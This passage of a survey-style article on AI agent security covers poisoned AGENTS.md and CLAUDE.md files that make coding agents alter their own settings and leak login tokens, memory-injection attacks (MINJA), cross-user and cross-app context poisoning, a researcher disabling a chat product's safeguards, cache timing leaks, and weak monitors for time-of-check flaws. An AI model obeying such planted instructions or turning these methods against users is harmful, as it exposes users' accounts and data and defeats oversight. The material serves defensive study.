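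The file was 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex refuses a short request to install the package, but it followed the long version in more than 90% of Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. Before installing anything, Codex changed its own settings. These are not tied to one folder, so Codex keeps running the attacker's command in later sessions on other projects. Deleting the file from Downloads would not undo the change.

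Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md instead, so the researchers tested it with a CLAUDE.md file they wrote themselves. The file contained an instruction to change Claude Code's settings so that its requests would go through a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half the tests. The requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. This attack was a demonstration, but someone had planted the Codex file on a real customer's machine.

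Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* gives some evidence of users' exposure. Half the customers of Forever, a company that monitors AI agents, ran an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers may use agents more than most people do. Clubic also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have no flaw to patch, because an agent that follows the rule file in its folder is working as designed.

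Other attempts appeared at about the same time. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), by Workloft, a team that runs its own coding agents, says the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files. As with Microsoft's prompts, this is the number of places where attackers put text, not the number of people whose agents obeyed it.

Some malware in the same folders doesn't rely on the model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that attached one malicious program to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The software around the model runs the commands in these files when a developer opens a folder or installs packages. Miasma is a real attack on users of coding agents, but it is not evidence that stored prompt injections work.

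An attacker can also use an agent's memory to control the agent rather than to deceive its owner. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in November 2026 by researchers at the security company Darktrace, who started from a developer's computer that they had already compromised. They used a stolen Claude API key to create a memory store, a set of text files that Anthropic's platform keeps for agents. The researchers wrote jobs in one file, and Claude Code carried them out and wrote the results in another. After nine jobs, it had found a password, broken into an account on the simulated company network and copied out a 1-gigabyte file.

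All of this traffic went to Anthropic's servers, so it looked like a coding agent's normal activity. Darktrace has not seen the technique in real attacks and told Anthropic about it only as a courtesy, because it exploits no vulnerability.

### How often attackers use it

Attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia. He says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that most examples come from security researchers and that organisations therefore have time to prepare.

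The published cases of theft and sabotage through an assistant's memory support him, because researchers carried out all of the published leaks through ChatGPT, Windsurf and Bedrock. Microsoft's findings don't contradict this if "attackers" means criminals, but they do show that people had manipulated memory outside the laboratory by February 2026. His view fits coding agents less well, because attackers have already planted instruction files for them. Those files are persistent state, though many people would not call them memory.

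MITRE is also cautious. In July 2026, it rated the poisoning of an agent's memory below confirmed real-world use. Five months earlier, Microsoft had listed the same technique among those it had observed. The reason may be that they differ on whether to count an attempt when nobody knows if it changed the memory.

The lack of confirmed harm is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To trace a poor recommendation to an attack, a user would have to suspect the assistant, find the memory responsible and connect it to a link they clicked weeks before. If the application did not record where the memory came from, the entry itself would not help. A less worrying explanation is that criminals have easier options. Radware's researchers could steal data from a connected mailbox with one malicious email and no stored memory, so a thief need not wait for a later session.

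## When one user's data reaches another user

The attacks described so far require someone to plant text and a model to act on it. One user's data can also reach another user without an attacker, and often without any mistake by the model. An application fetches histories, saves state and delivers replies for thousands of users at once, and an ordinary bug in any of these steps can link data to the wrong user.

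### Replies delivered to the wrong person

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in an open-source library. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in a fast data store called Redis and shared a pool of connections to it. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the queue and was returned for the next request on that connection, even if that request came from a different user.

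Most of these mix-ups caused an error because the leftover data was of the wrong type. When the type matched, the application accepted another user's data as valid. The problem appeared after OpenAI made a server change at 1 a.m. that day, which caused a spike in cancelled requests.

The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details reached someone else, since a subscriber had to open a misaddressed email or a particular account page during that time. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a fix and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

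Google had a similar fault in September 2025. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies (servers that relay traffic) mishandled requests with a certain header. The connection then delivered the response to one request as the answer to the next. The fault affected streamed replies from Claude, DeepSeek and other outside models that Google hosts, but not Gemini. Google fixed it for Claude within three days and everywhere within five.

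Real users received other people's data in both cases. Most of the failures below are known only because researchers found them in tests or a company found its own bug.

### How Agno saved one user's state to another's session

An application that saves data under the wrong identity can keep returning it, whereas a misdelivered reply appears only once. Agno, a framework for building agents, had such a flaw (CVE-2025-64168). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes it as a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Under heavy load, Agno could save one session's state to a different session.

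For example, Ana and Ben use the same travel assistant at almost the same moment, and the session state holds details such as a passport number. The database entry gives only the cause and the result, so the timings and steps below are a simplified reconstruction.

| Time | Ana's request (session A) | Ben's request (session B) | State in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts and loads Ana's state | Not yet sent | Ana's |
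| 10 ms | Waits for the model | Starts and loads Ben's state | Ben's |
| 900 ms | Gets its reply and saves the shared state under session A | Waits for the model | Ben's |
| 1,200 ms | Finished | Gets its reply and saves the shared state under session B | Ben's |

Both sessions now contain Ben's details, and Ana's are gone. When Ana sends her next message, the application puts Ben's passport number into her context, and nothing there indicates that it belongs to someone else. If Ben had written two seconds later, nothing would have gone wrong, so a developer who tests with one user at a time would never see the fault.

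Months earlier, a developer named arun477 had described the same symptom on Agno's forum in *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*. The developer reported that the database showed the correct chat history for each session but identical session state in both. This happened when the agents ran in threads, which share memory, but not in separate processes. It may have been a different bug, because arun477 had created a separate agent for each session.

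GCVE rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation when it published the entry. The flaw would be hard to exploit because an attacker would need to get the timing right and could not easily choose whose data they got.

Agno fixed the flaw in version 2.2.2, in October 2025. A week later, Agno's *Unified RunContext streamlines orchestration across tools, hooks, and functions* (2025) introduced an object that carries session state through each run. Keeping each request's state separate is a standard fix for this kind of race condition, although Agno presented the change as a convenience for developers. Strands Agents also added protection against parallel calls corrupting an agent's state, and Cloudflare (2026) told developers to change any code that keeps a single server object in a global variable.

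### Missing checks on who owns the data

An application has to check who is making a request and then whether that person may see the data. Several AI services made only the first check.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies run their cloud systems, checked that a visitor had a valid Microsoft business login but not that it belonged to the right organisation. An outsider could watch the agent's live activity, including users' prompts, commands and credentials, according to daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations*. Walker (2026), in *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT*, reports that any logged-in user of the agent platform AutoGPT who knew the identifier of someone else's chat could read it and lock the owner out. A related flaw in the chat interface Open WebUI let one user run code in another's session.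 The fix checks that the session belongs to the user making the request, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59216*.

A bug in Asana's connector for AI applications may have let users see other organisations' projects and tasks in the company's project-management software. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking such applications to other software. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug seems to have been there from the connector's launch on 1 May 2025 until Asana found it on 4 June. Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), but there was no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error.

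Searches need the same check. Suppose the two competing law firms that share a legal assistant are on opposite sides of a case. The assistant uses a semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. A lawyer at the first firm asks for the most their client would pay to settle, and the cache saves the answer. When a lawyer at the second firm asks nearly the same question, the cache finds a match and returns the first firm's answer.

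A safe cache returns a saved answer only if it meets two conditions:

sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ and tᵢ = t

Here q is the new question, qᵢ is the saved one, and sim measures how close their embeddings are. The threshold τ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match, and t and tᵢ are the tenants that asked the two questions. The second condition, the tenant filter, is needed however high τ is, because the two lawyers may use exactly the same words. Even with this filter, an employee who asks how much holiday they have left could get a colleague's answer, so personal answers need a user filter as well. Document search has the same weakness if one collection holds several tenants' files.

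None of the confirmed failures described here began in a semantic cache, so the law firms illustrate a risk and not a known incident.

### Access through someone else's login

After a user logs in, their browser identifies them by sending a secret called a login token, and anyone who steals the token can act as that user. In July 2026 the security company Sand Security disclosed WriteOut, a flaw in Writer, an AI platform for businesses. According to the newsletter openmatter, an attacker could create an agent in their own account and share a link to a preview of it. If a signed-in customer opened the link, the attacker gained access to the customer's account.

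The attacker could then read the victim's private chats and documents, and reach connected services and stored credentials for AI models. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* quotes Sand Security's assessment that an outsider could take over any organisation on Writer with only a link. However, the attacker could gain administrative control only if the role of the person who opened the link allowed it. The flaw has a patch.

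LangSmith, a platform for developers of AI applications, had a comparable weakness. It did not validate a web address in a link, so an attacker could use the link to steal a signed-in user's token. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) dates the fix to December 2025.

In October 2026 the security company Parameter found that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose all of a user's private chats. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) explains that the fault was in an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. The keyboard accepted content from other windows without properly checking where it came from, which let an attacker's code run as part of ChatGPT's site. OpenAI blocked the attack eight days after Parameter reported it, and Parameter found no sign that anyone had used it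 on real users.

A different ChatGPT flaw combined poor isolation with prompt injection. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that should not be able to communicate across accounts. Check Point Research found that they could all reach the same internal service for installing software, where any container could leave notes for any other. In the demonstration described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the victim's ChatGPT first had to receive a prompt or shared conversation that directed it to the notes. It then followed the attacker's instructions in the notes to fetch email from the victim's Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's session, while answering the victim's question normally. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has since confirmed that it shut down the shared service.

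### What response times reveal

A prompt cache can reveal something about another user's text without returning any of it. To process a prompt, a model computes intermediate values for each token. The provider can save these values and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the answer to the later prompt starts sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

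Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To look for sharing between customers, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. For comparison, they sent new random prompts that nobody could have sent before. They did each 250 times, measured how long the first token took to arrive, and compared the two sets of times:

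D = maxₜ [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of repeated prompts whose first token had arrived by time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for new prompts. If the first token had arrived within 0.3 seconds for 80% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones, D would be at least 0.7. Without a cache, the two sets of response times should be similar. The researchers reported caching only if the chance of such a large gap without a cache was below one in 100 million.

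They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but shared GPT-4o mini's cache only within an organisation. Average precision, which measures how well response times separated cached prompts from new ones, was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. It fell towards 0.5 when the prompts or their shared beginnings were short.

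This lets an attacker test a guess about someone's prompt, but not read the prompt directly. Gu and colleagues considered reconstructing prompts one token at a time, but could not make it work because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each test also put the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoiled any repeat. They suggest that a prompt that follows a known form, with only a few private details to guess, might be an easier target.

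At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. The counts therefore describe late 2024, not current services. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak, and Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of caching's speed benefit because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. They did not test semantic caches but think similar timing attacks would probably work on them.

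### Telling a leak from an invention

If an assistant shows Ana a stranger's name, address and complaint about a delivery, that is weak evidence that another user's data leaked, even if the stranger exists. Language models can generate convincing but made-up details, and they sometimes repeat real ones from their training data. Asking the model where the text came from doesn't help, because that answer may be made up too.

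The provider can check its logs to see whether the stranger's data was in Ana's context or whether she received the reply to someone else's request. After the March 2023 exposure, OpenAI searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several data sources to identify the affected users. In the Agno forum report, the evidence was in the database, not in a model's output.

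An outside researcher can test for a leak by planting a marker in one account and looking for it in another. Check Point's researchers wrote a value from one account's container and read it back from another's moments later. If the marker is a long random string, a model could not plausibly guess it or have learned it in training. Testing for timing leaks requires a comparison, such as with the new random prompts in Gu and colleagues' audit, because a single fast reply might only mean that the server was not busy.

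A test that finds no leak is less informative than one that does. A race condition may appear only under heavy load, so a hundred clean attempts on a quiet system do not rule one out.

### What is different about AI applications

Most of these faults are familiar from other web applications. One flaw in Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots, let a logged-in user read files on the server. Commenting on Chainlit's flaws, the security company Zafran said that long-standing kinds of vulnerability are being built into AI infrastructure (quoted in The Hacker News, *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft*, 2026). Timing attacks on caches are also much older than language models.

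Similarity search makes a missing filter harder to notice. An ordinary cache looks up an exact key, which usually includes the user's identity, and returns nothing if the key is absent. A similarity search returns the nearest entry, which is likely to look relevant no matter who owns it. In March 2023, most misdirected data caused an error because it was the wrong type, which limited the damage. But a model accepts any text, so another user's record in its context is unlikely to cause an error.

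Models also mix text from several owners. A database can check permissions for each record, but a summary of a group chat may combine one person's salary with another's travel plans in a single sentence. The application has to either apply the strictest owner's permissions to the whole summary or trust a model to separate the parts. This mixing can also change the answers other users get without revealing anything private.

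An agent may also hold many people's permissions at once. Lasso Security calls this an identity mesh, in which identities from several systems merge into one agent. An assistant in a team's group chat might have access to the manager's calendar, the accountant's files and everyone's email. If a new employee asks the assistant about salaries, the file service receives a valid request under the accountant's login that doesn't identify the new employee. The application has to check what the new employee is allowed to see before the agent uses the accountant's access.

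## When one user's information changes another user's results

An application can keep every user's data private and still let one user cause wrong answers or actions for another. Security engineers call this a loss of integrity. It can happen whenever an agent keeps something from its work for one user and uses it when working for another.

Developers share memory between users so that an agent can reuse what it has learned. If an agent has worked out how to answer one doctor's question about a patient database, it can use the same method for the next doctor. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that shares such experience between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. The two can be hard to separate, because one record may contain both a method worth sharing and a choice that suited only the person who made it.

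Cross-user contamination occurs when reusing one user's information makes another user's results worse. Someone may cause it deliberately, or it may happen without ill intent.

### MINJA: a false record that the agent writes itself

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a deliberate attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers. They can't edit the memory directly or interfere with anyone else's questions. The attack requires all users to share one memory bank.

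The agents in the study store each finished task as a question paired with the reasoning steps that answered it. Given a new question, an agent retrieves the most similar pairs and uses them as examples to imitate. Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The two kinds of record look like this:

Normal record: (question about A, steps that look up A)

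Malicious record: (question about A, bridging step + steps that look up B)

The bridging step is a false statement that makes the switch seem logical, such as a claim that A's data is now in B's file.

An agent would not write the second record unprompted, so the attacker first asks a question about A with the false explanation attached. The agent accepts the explanation, looks up B and stores the result. The attacker then repeats the question with part of the explanation removed, and the agent can retrieve its earlier record and copy the missing reasoning. After four or five rounds, the question no longer contains the explanation, but the agent still switches patients. The last record contains an innocent-looking question, so it closely matches what a doctor might ask.

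Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, which writes code to query health records. They used two collections of real hospital data, MIMIC-III and eICU. For each row below, they tested nine victim-substitute pairs and mixed 10 or 15 attack questions per pair with 30 or 50 ordinary ones.

| Agent and task | Model | Write rate | Later questions answered as the attacker wanted |
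|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, switching patients (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, switching medications (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, switching products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, switching products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for writing and 76.8% for later questions. The second figure covers both retrieval and activation, but it was measured after a series of attack questions about the same victim, so it is not comparable with the end-to-end rate for a single planted document.

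The agents' performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points on average in the health and shopping tests, so the attack would be hard to notice from general performance. Performance fell by ten points on the multiple-choice questions.

### Whether MINJA works in a memory already in use

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these conditions were too favourable to the attacker. They repeated the patient-switching attack on a health-records agent, using 50 wordings of the false explanation. They then added six legitimate records to the memory before the attack, two of them about the victim.

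| Memory at the start | Records retrieved per question | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attacker asked two questions in the first two tests and four in the others. Doubling the number of attack questions made no significant difference on its own, but retrieving more records did. By the last test, the memory would have held ten records (six legitimate and four from the attack), so a search for ten returned all of them, but most attacks still failed.

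Six records seem a small obstacle, especially since Dong and colleagues had already tested MINJA alongside as many as 100 ordinary questions. As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed on the shopping agent.

The results probably differ because of what the legitimate records were about. None of Dong and colleagues' ordinary questions mentioned the victim, whereas two of the six records in the later study did. Those two compete with the false record whenever someone asks about that patient. If this is right, a patient with a long history of genuine queries is much safer than one nobody has asked about, however large the memory is.

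The search method may also matter. Sunil and colleagues ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues compared embeddings. The later study also used only one pair of patients, and its description of the injection rate mixes writing with retrieval, so it's unclear at which stage the attacks on GPT-4o-mini failed.

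*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) shows that a populated memory is not always enough protection. In an attack similar to MINJA, a user fed false company policies to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent wrote them into a memory that already held 20 legitimate entries. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials. But the retrieval pool also held 20 entries, nearly the whole memory, so the false policy faced little competition for a place. In three of the 15 scenarios, the agent resisted because the false policy was implausible.

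### Agents that share a conversation

In a group chat, one person's message can affect another person's request even if the agent doesn't search for anything, because the agent reads the whole conversation. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the deliberate version cross-user poisoning. For example, one member tells the agent to include a certain link in every reminder, and the agent agrees. When another member later asks for their reminder, it contains the attacker's link.

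Defences against indirect prompt injection don't help much here because the instruction comes from a user, and an agent in a group has to take instructions from several users to be useful. So it has to decide whose requests each instruction should apply to. Patlan and colleagues point out that models learn to distinguish broad roles, such as user and assistant, but not one user from another.

The researchers carried out the attack on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, in their own Discord server. They first had to use the chat to disable Continua's safeguards against this kind of transfer between users. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another user's account.

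MURMUR, a framework for controlled tests, turns single-user tasks into group tasks with simulated users. The tasks involved airline bookings, office work and Slack. The table shows how often one attack affected one other task, with and without a filter that scans incoming messages for injections.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
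| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |

The weakest model was the hardest to attack, perhaps because it was also worse at applying a rule from one task to another. On the Slack tasks, Sonnet 4 followed the attacker's instruction 98% of the time when it came from another user, but only 1% of the time when it came in content returned by a tool. The true gap is probably smaller, because the injections in tool content used standard templates from a 2024 benchmark, which newer models resist well.

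When five tasks ran at once, most sessions had at least one successful attack. In most of those sessions, the attack affected at least four tasks, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages.

Patlan and colleagues then used a small model to sort messages by task, so the agent saw only the history of the relevant group. This reduced attack success to zero in all three settings. But sorting can't stop an attacker in the same group as the victim, and sorting errors sometimes hid information that users needed. With GPT-4.1, the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7%, although completion of office tasks rose slightly.

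These attacks cross between users but not necessarily between sessions, because all the tasks ran in one continuing conversation.

### One app that influences another

A single user's conversation can also involve several outside companies. ChatGPT lets users connect other companies' apps, and the apps in a conversation share its context so that ChatGPT can, for example, find a flight with one and add it to a calendar with another. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) showed in *Confused ChatGPT* that a malicious app can use this shared context to change what ChatGPT asks a different app to do, an attack they call cross-app context poisoning.

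In their demonstration, a user planning a trip to Tokyo asks an app for local attractions. The app returns a genuine list, but it also posts a message into the conversation saying that the user needs to go to Osaka instead. When the user later asks for hotels, ChatGPT passes Osaka to a legitimate hotel app, which works correctly and returns hotels in Osaka. The user is likely to blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

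This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority misuses it on behalf of a program with less. The malicious app cannot call the hotel app, but ChatGPT can, and the planted message changes how ChatGPT uses that ability.

The attack passes from one app to another within a session, but not between users. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the false destination could enter ChatGPT's memory and affect later sessions. They call the poison persistent because it lasts from one turn to the next.

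The app in the demonstration used a documented function for posting follow-up messages. Of the 888 apps in the catalogue in May 2026, 75 used this function, for example to ask ChatGPT to summarise their results. OpenAI could not remove it without breaking those apps. The researchers also found undocumented options that hid a message from the user and gave it the priority of a system instruction. The attack worked without these options, but they made it stronger. The researchers found no use of the options in the published apps whose code they analysed.

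All six ChatGPT models the researchers tested were vulnerable, though one needed a differently worded message. They report whether the attack could succeed on each model, but not how often it succeeded. They used their own unpublished apps, whereas a real attacker would have to get a malicious app through OpenAI's review and persuade the user to connect it.

### Contamination with no attacker

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, asked whether the same thing happens when everyone is honest. (This is not the team that built MemoryDojo.) In their main example, three people query the same health database:

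1. The first asks how many patients there were last year. The agent takes this to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0.
2. The second asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange.
3. The third asks the first person's question, word for word. The agent silently applies the second person's definition and answers 2, which is wrong.

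The second person did nothing wrong, and their definition was right for their own purpose. The agent kept the definition but not the fact that it applied to only one request.

To measure this, the researchers ran each later request twice, with and without the earlier interaction in the shared state:

y⁻ = f(x, R(S, x))

y⁺ = f(x, R(S⁺, x))

S is the shared state before the earlier user's interaction, and S⁺ is the shared state after the agent stores that interaction. As before, R is retrieval; x is the later request, and f is the agent. In the example, y⁻ is 0 and y⁺ is 2. Since only the stored interaction differs, a harmful change from y⁻ to y⁺ counts as contamination.

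Yang and colleagues distinguish three types, according to what the agent carries over:

| Type | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic contamination | One user's meaning for an ambiguous term | A user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, so the next user's list of common lab tests includes them |
| Transformation contamination | One user's rule for processing or presenting data | A user wants counts reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", so the next user gets "nonzero" instead of 1 |
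| Procedural contamination | One user's way of doing a task | A user counts each patient once, so the next user's ranking of common procedures ignores repeats |

In tests of EHRAgent with a shared memory, the contamination rate was 59.6% on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU. It was 57.4% on MURMUR's Slack tasks with a shared conversation.

Transformation contamination affected about two-thirds of runs on each health database but only 20% on Slack. A rounding rule changes a number in a database answer, whereas a formatting habit rarely makes a chat message wrong. Semantic contamination was common in both settings, at 59–89%. In one Slack case, a user had said that the main channel was for official announcements only. When a later user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent chose a smaller one.

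These rates don't show how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tests to produce it. They wrote the 34 conventions by hand and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without the earlier interaction. In the health tests, the agent retrieved four of the five records in memory, so the result is closer to how often the agent applies a convention that is already in its context. A real memory might hold thousands of records, and most later requests would be unrelated to the convention.

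All the tests used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. Some results are based on only three conventions. On Slack, a judge model checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier convention, so an unrequested "action item" at the end of a summary could count as much as a survey in the wrong channel.

### Why cleaning the text is not enough

Yang and colleagues also tested a sanitiser, which uses a language model to rewrite each interaction before the application stores it. The rewrite keeps the task and the reusable facts but removes personal definitions, formats and working habits. If the model can't separate the two kinds of information safely, the application stores nothing. The table shows contamination rates without the sanitiser, then with it.

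| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The sanitiser nearly solved the problem on Slack, where the shared state is conversation, because deleting the sentence that states a convention removes the convention from the record. A record in EHRAgent's memory also contains the program that answered the question, and that program can include the same convention in its code.

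In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser removed the user's instruction from the question but didn't change the code. A later user asked for the ordinary change, from the first reading to the last. The agent reused the code and answered 26, when the correct answer was −1.

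The cleaned record may be harder to diagnose than the original because it now pairs a general question with code written for a special case and no longer contains the sentence that explained why the two differ.

Some conventions would be easier to remove from code than others. Rounding may be a single function call, which a program could find and delete. A procedural convention can determine which tables the code joins and in what order, so there is no single line to remove. This is consistent with the small reductions for procedural contamination on both health databases.

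Database complexity also seems to matter. Most MIMIC-III queries combine three or more tables. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes new code harder to write, so the agent copies more from the stored solution. They propose generating a new solution from a cleaned description instead of reusing old code, but they did not test this. Generating new solutions would lose part of the saving that made shared memory attractive.

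Cleaning one memory bank also leaves other routes open for contamination. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination that spreads through messages between agents and through data that tools pass along. In one study it covers, researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory, and some agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

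### A vulnerability or a reliability fault?

Yang and colleagues call accidental contamination a robustness problem. In their tests, the second user had permission to add to the shared state and the third had permission to use it, so nobody bypassed an access control. There was also no malicious text for a filter to catch. Similarly, if a colleague changes a formula in a shared spreadsheet and someone else's total comes out wrong, few people would report the error as a security flaw.

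This behaviour is arguably a vulnerability because an attacker could use it deliberately. Suppose a hospital manager wants another department's figures to look better. The manager can ask a question that includes a convenient definition, and the agent will store the same record that an honest user would have left. Unlike a MINJA attacker, the manager doesn't need to invent a false explanation or repeat the question in shorter and shorter forms.

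The victim may also have no way to notice the failure. On eICU, 98% of the contaminated failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of such failures, probably because borrowed code is more likely to break on a complicated database. An agent that nearly always gives an answer is more dangerous because its failures are harder to notice.

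Whether the accidental case is a security matter depends largely on what the application promised its users. A team that chooses to share memory has accepted that members will influence one another's results, so an unwanted definition is a reliability fault, though a dishonest member could exploit it. Between tenants, it is a vulnerability even if nobody meant harm, because the service promised to keep them separate. Many users fall between these two cases because they may not know that an agent shares what it learns from them. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends asking for their consent first and letting them inspect and delete what the agent has learned. It also warns that the low leakage in its own tests does not justify deploying a shared memory without access control.

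How a problem is classified affects who deals with it. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues reported cross-app poisoning, which did involve an attacker, to OpenAI's security programme. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope because the programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour, not as a platform flaw. In May, the function and its undocumented options were still available to every connected app.

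## Security decisions that go out of date

In the shared-memory experiments, an agent kept one user's definition of "last year" but not the fact that it applied to a single request. Applications can lose the context of security decisions in the same way. When a user clicks "allow", the decision applies to that user, a particular object (such as a file or command), a particular purpose and a particular time. The application may save only the name of the command and keep relying on the decision after the other details have changed.

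*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and identifies four root causes of the problems they study. One is that software checks authorisation once and then trusts it indefinitely. This category includes both flaws that last a fraction of a second and permissions that last for years. The grouping is Rashidi's interpretation, but it is useful because checking authorisation again just before acting might remedy them all.

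### Between the check and the action

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if it had not. For example:

| Time | What the agent does | State of the payment file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Opens the file and finds the supplier's usual account number | Correct |
| 0.8 s | Waits while the model works out the next step | Someone replaces the account number |
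| 1.7 s | Sends the file to the bank | Wrong account |

The check gave the right answer, but the bank receives a file the agent never checked. Conventional programs often prevent this by combining the check and the action into one operation. An agent usually can't, because the model has to read the first result before it requests the next step. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds between such steps in a set of Slack tasks.

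They built the benchmark TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, an existing collection of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged that in 56 of these, a later step relied on information from an earlier step that could have changed in between. The benchmark counts these risky sequences, not successful attacks.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice of steps.

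The second is a monitor that stops the agent before a risky pair of tool calls. GPT-4o decided in advance which pairs were risky, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself. It did poorly because the risk often depends on what the user asked for, which isn't in the tool descriptions.

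The third fuses two risky calls into a single tool. In the Slack tasks, this cut the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. It removes the model's turn between the calls, so it can't help when the model has to use the first result to decide whether to act.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are shares of the 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. Both figures may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, they leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

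### Web pages that change while an agent is planning

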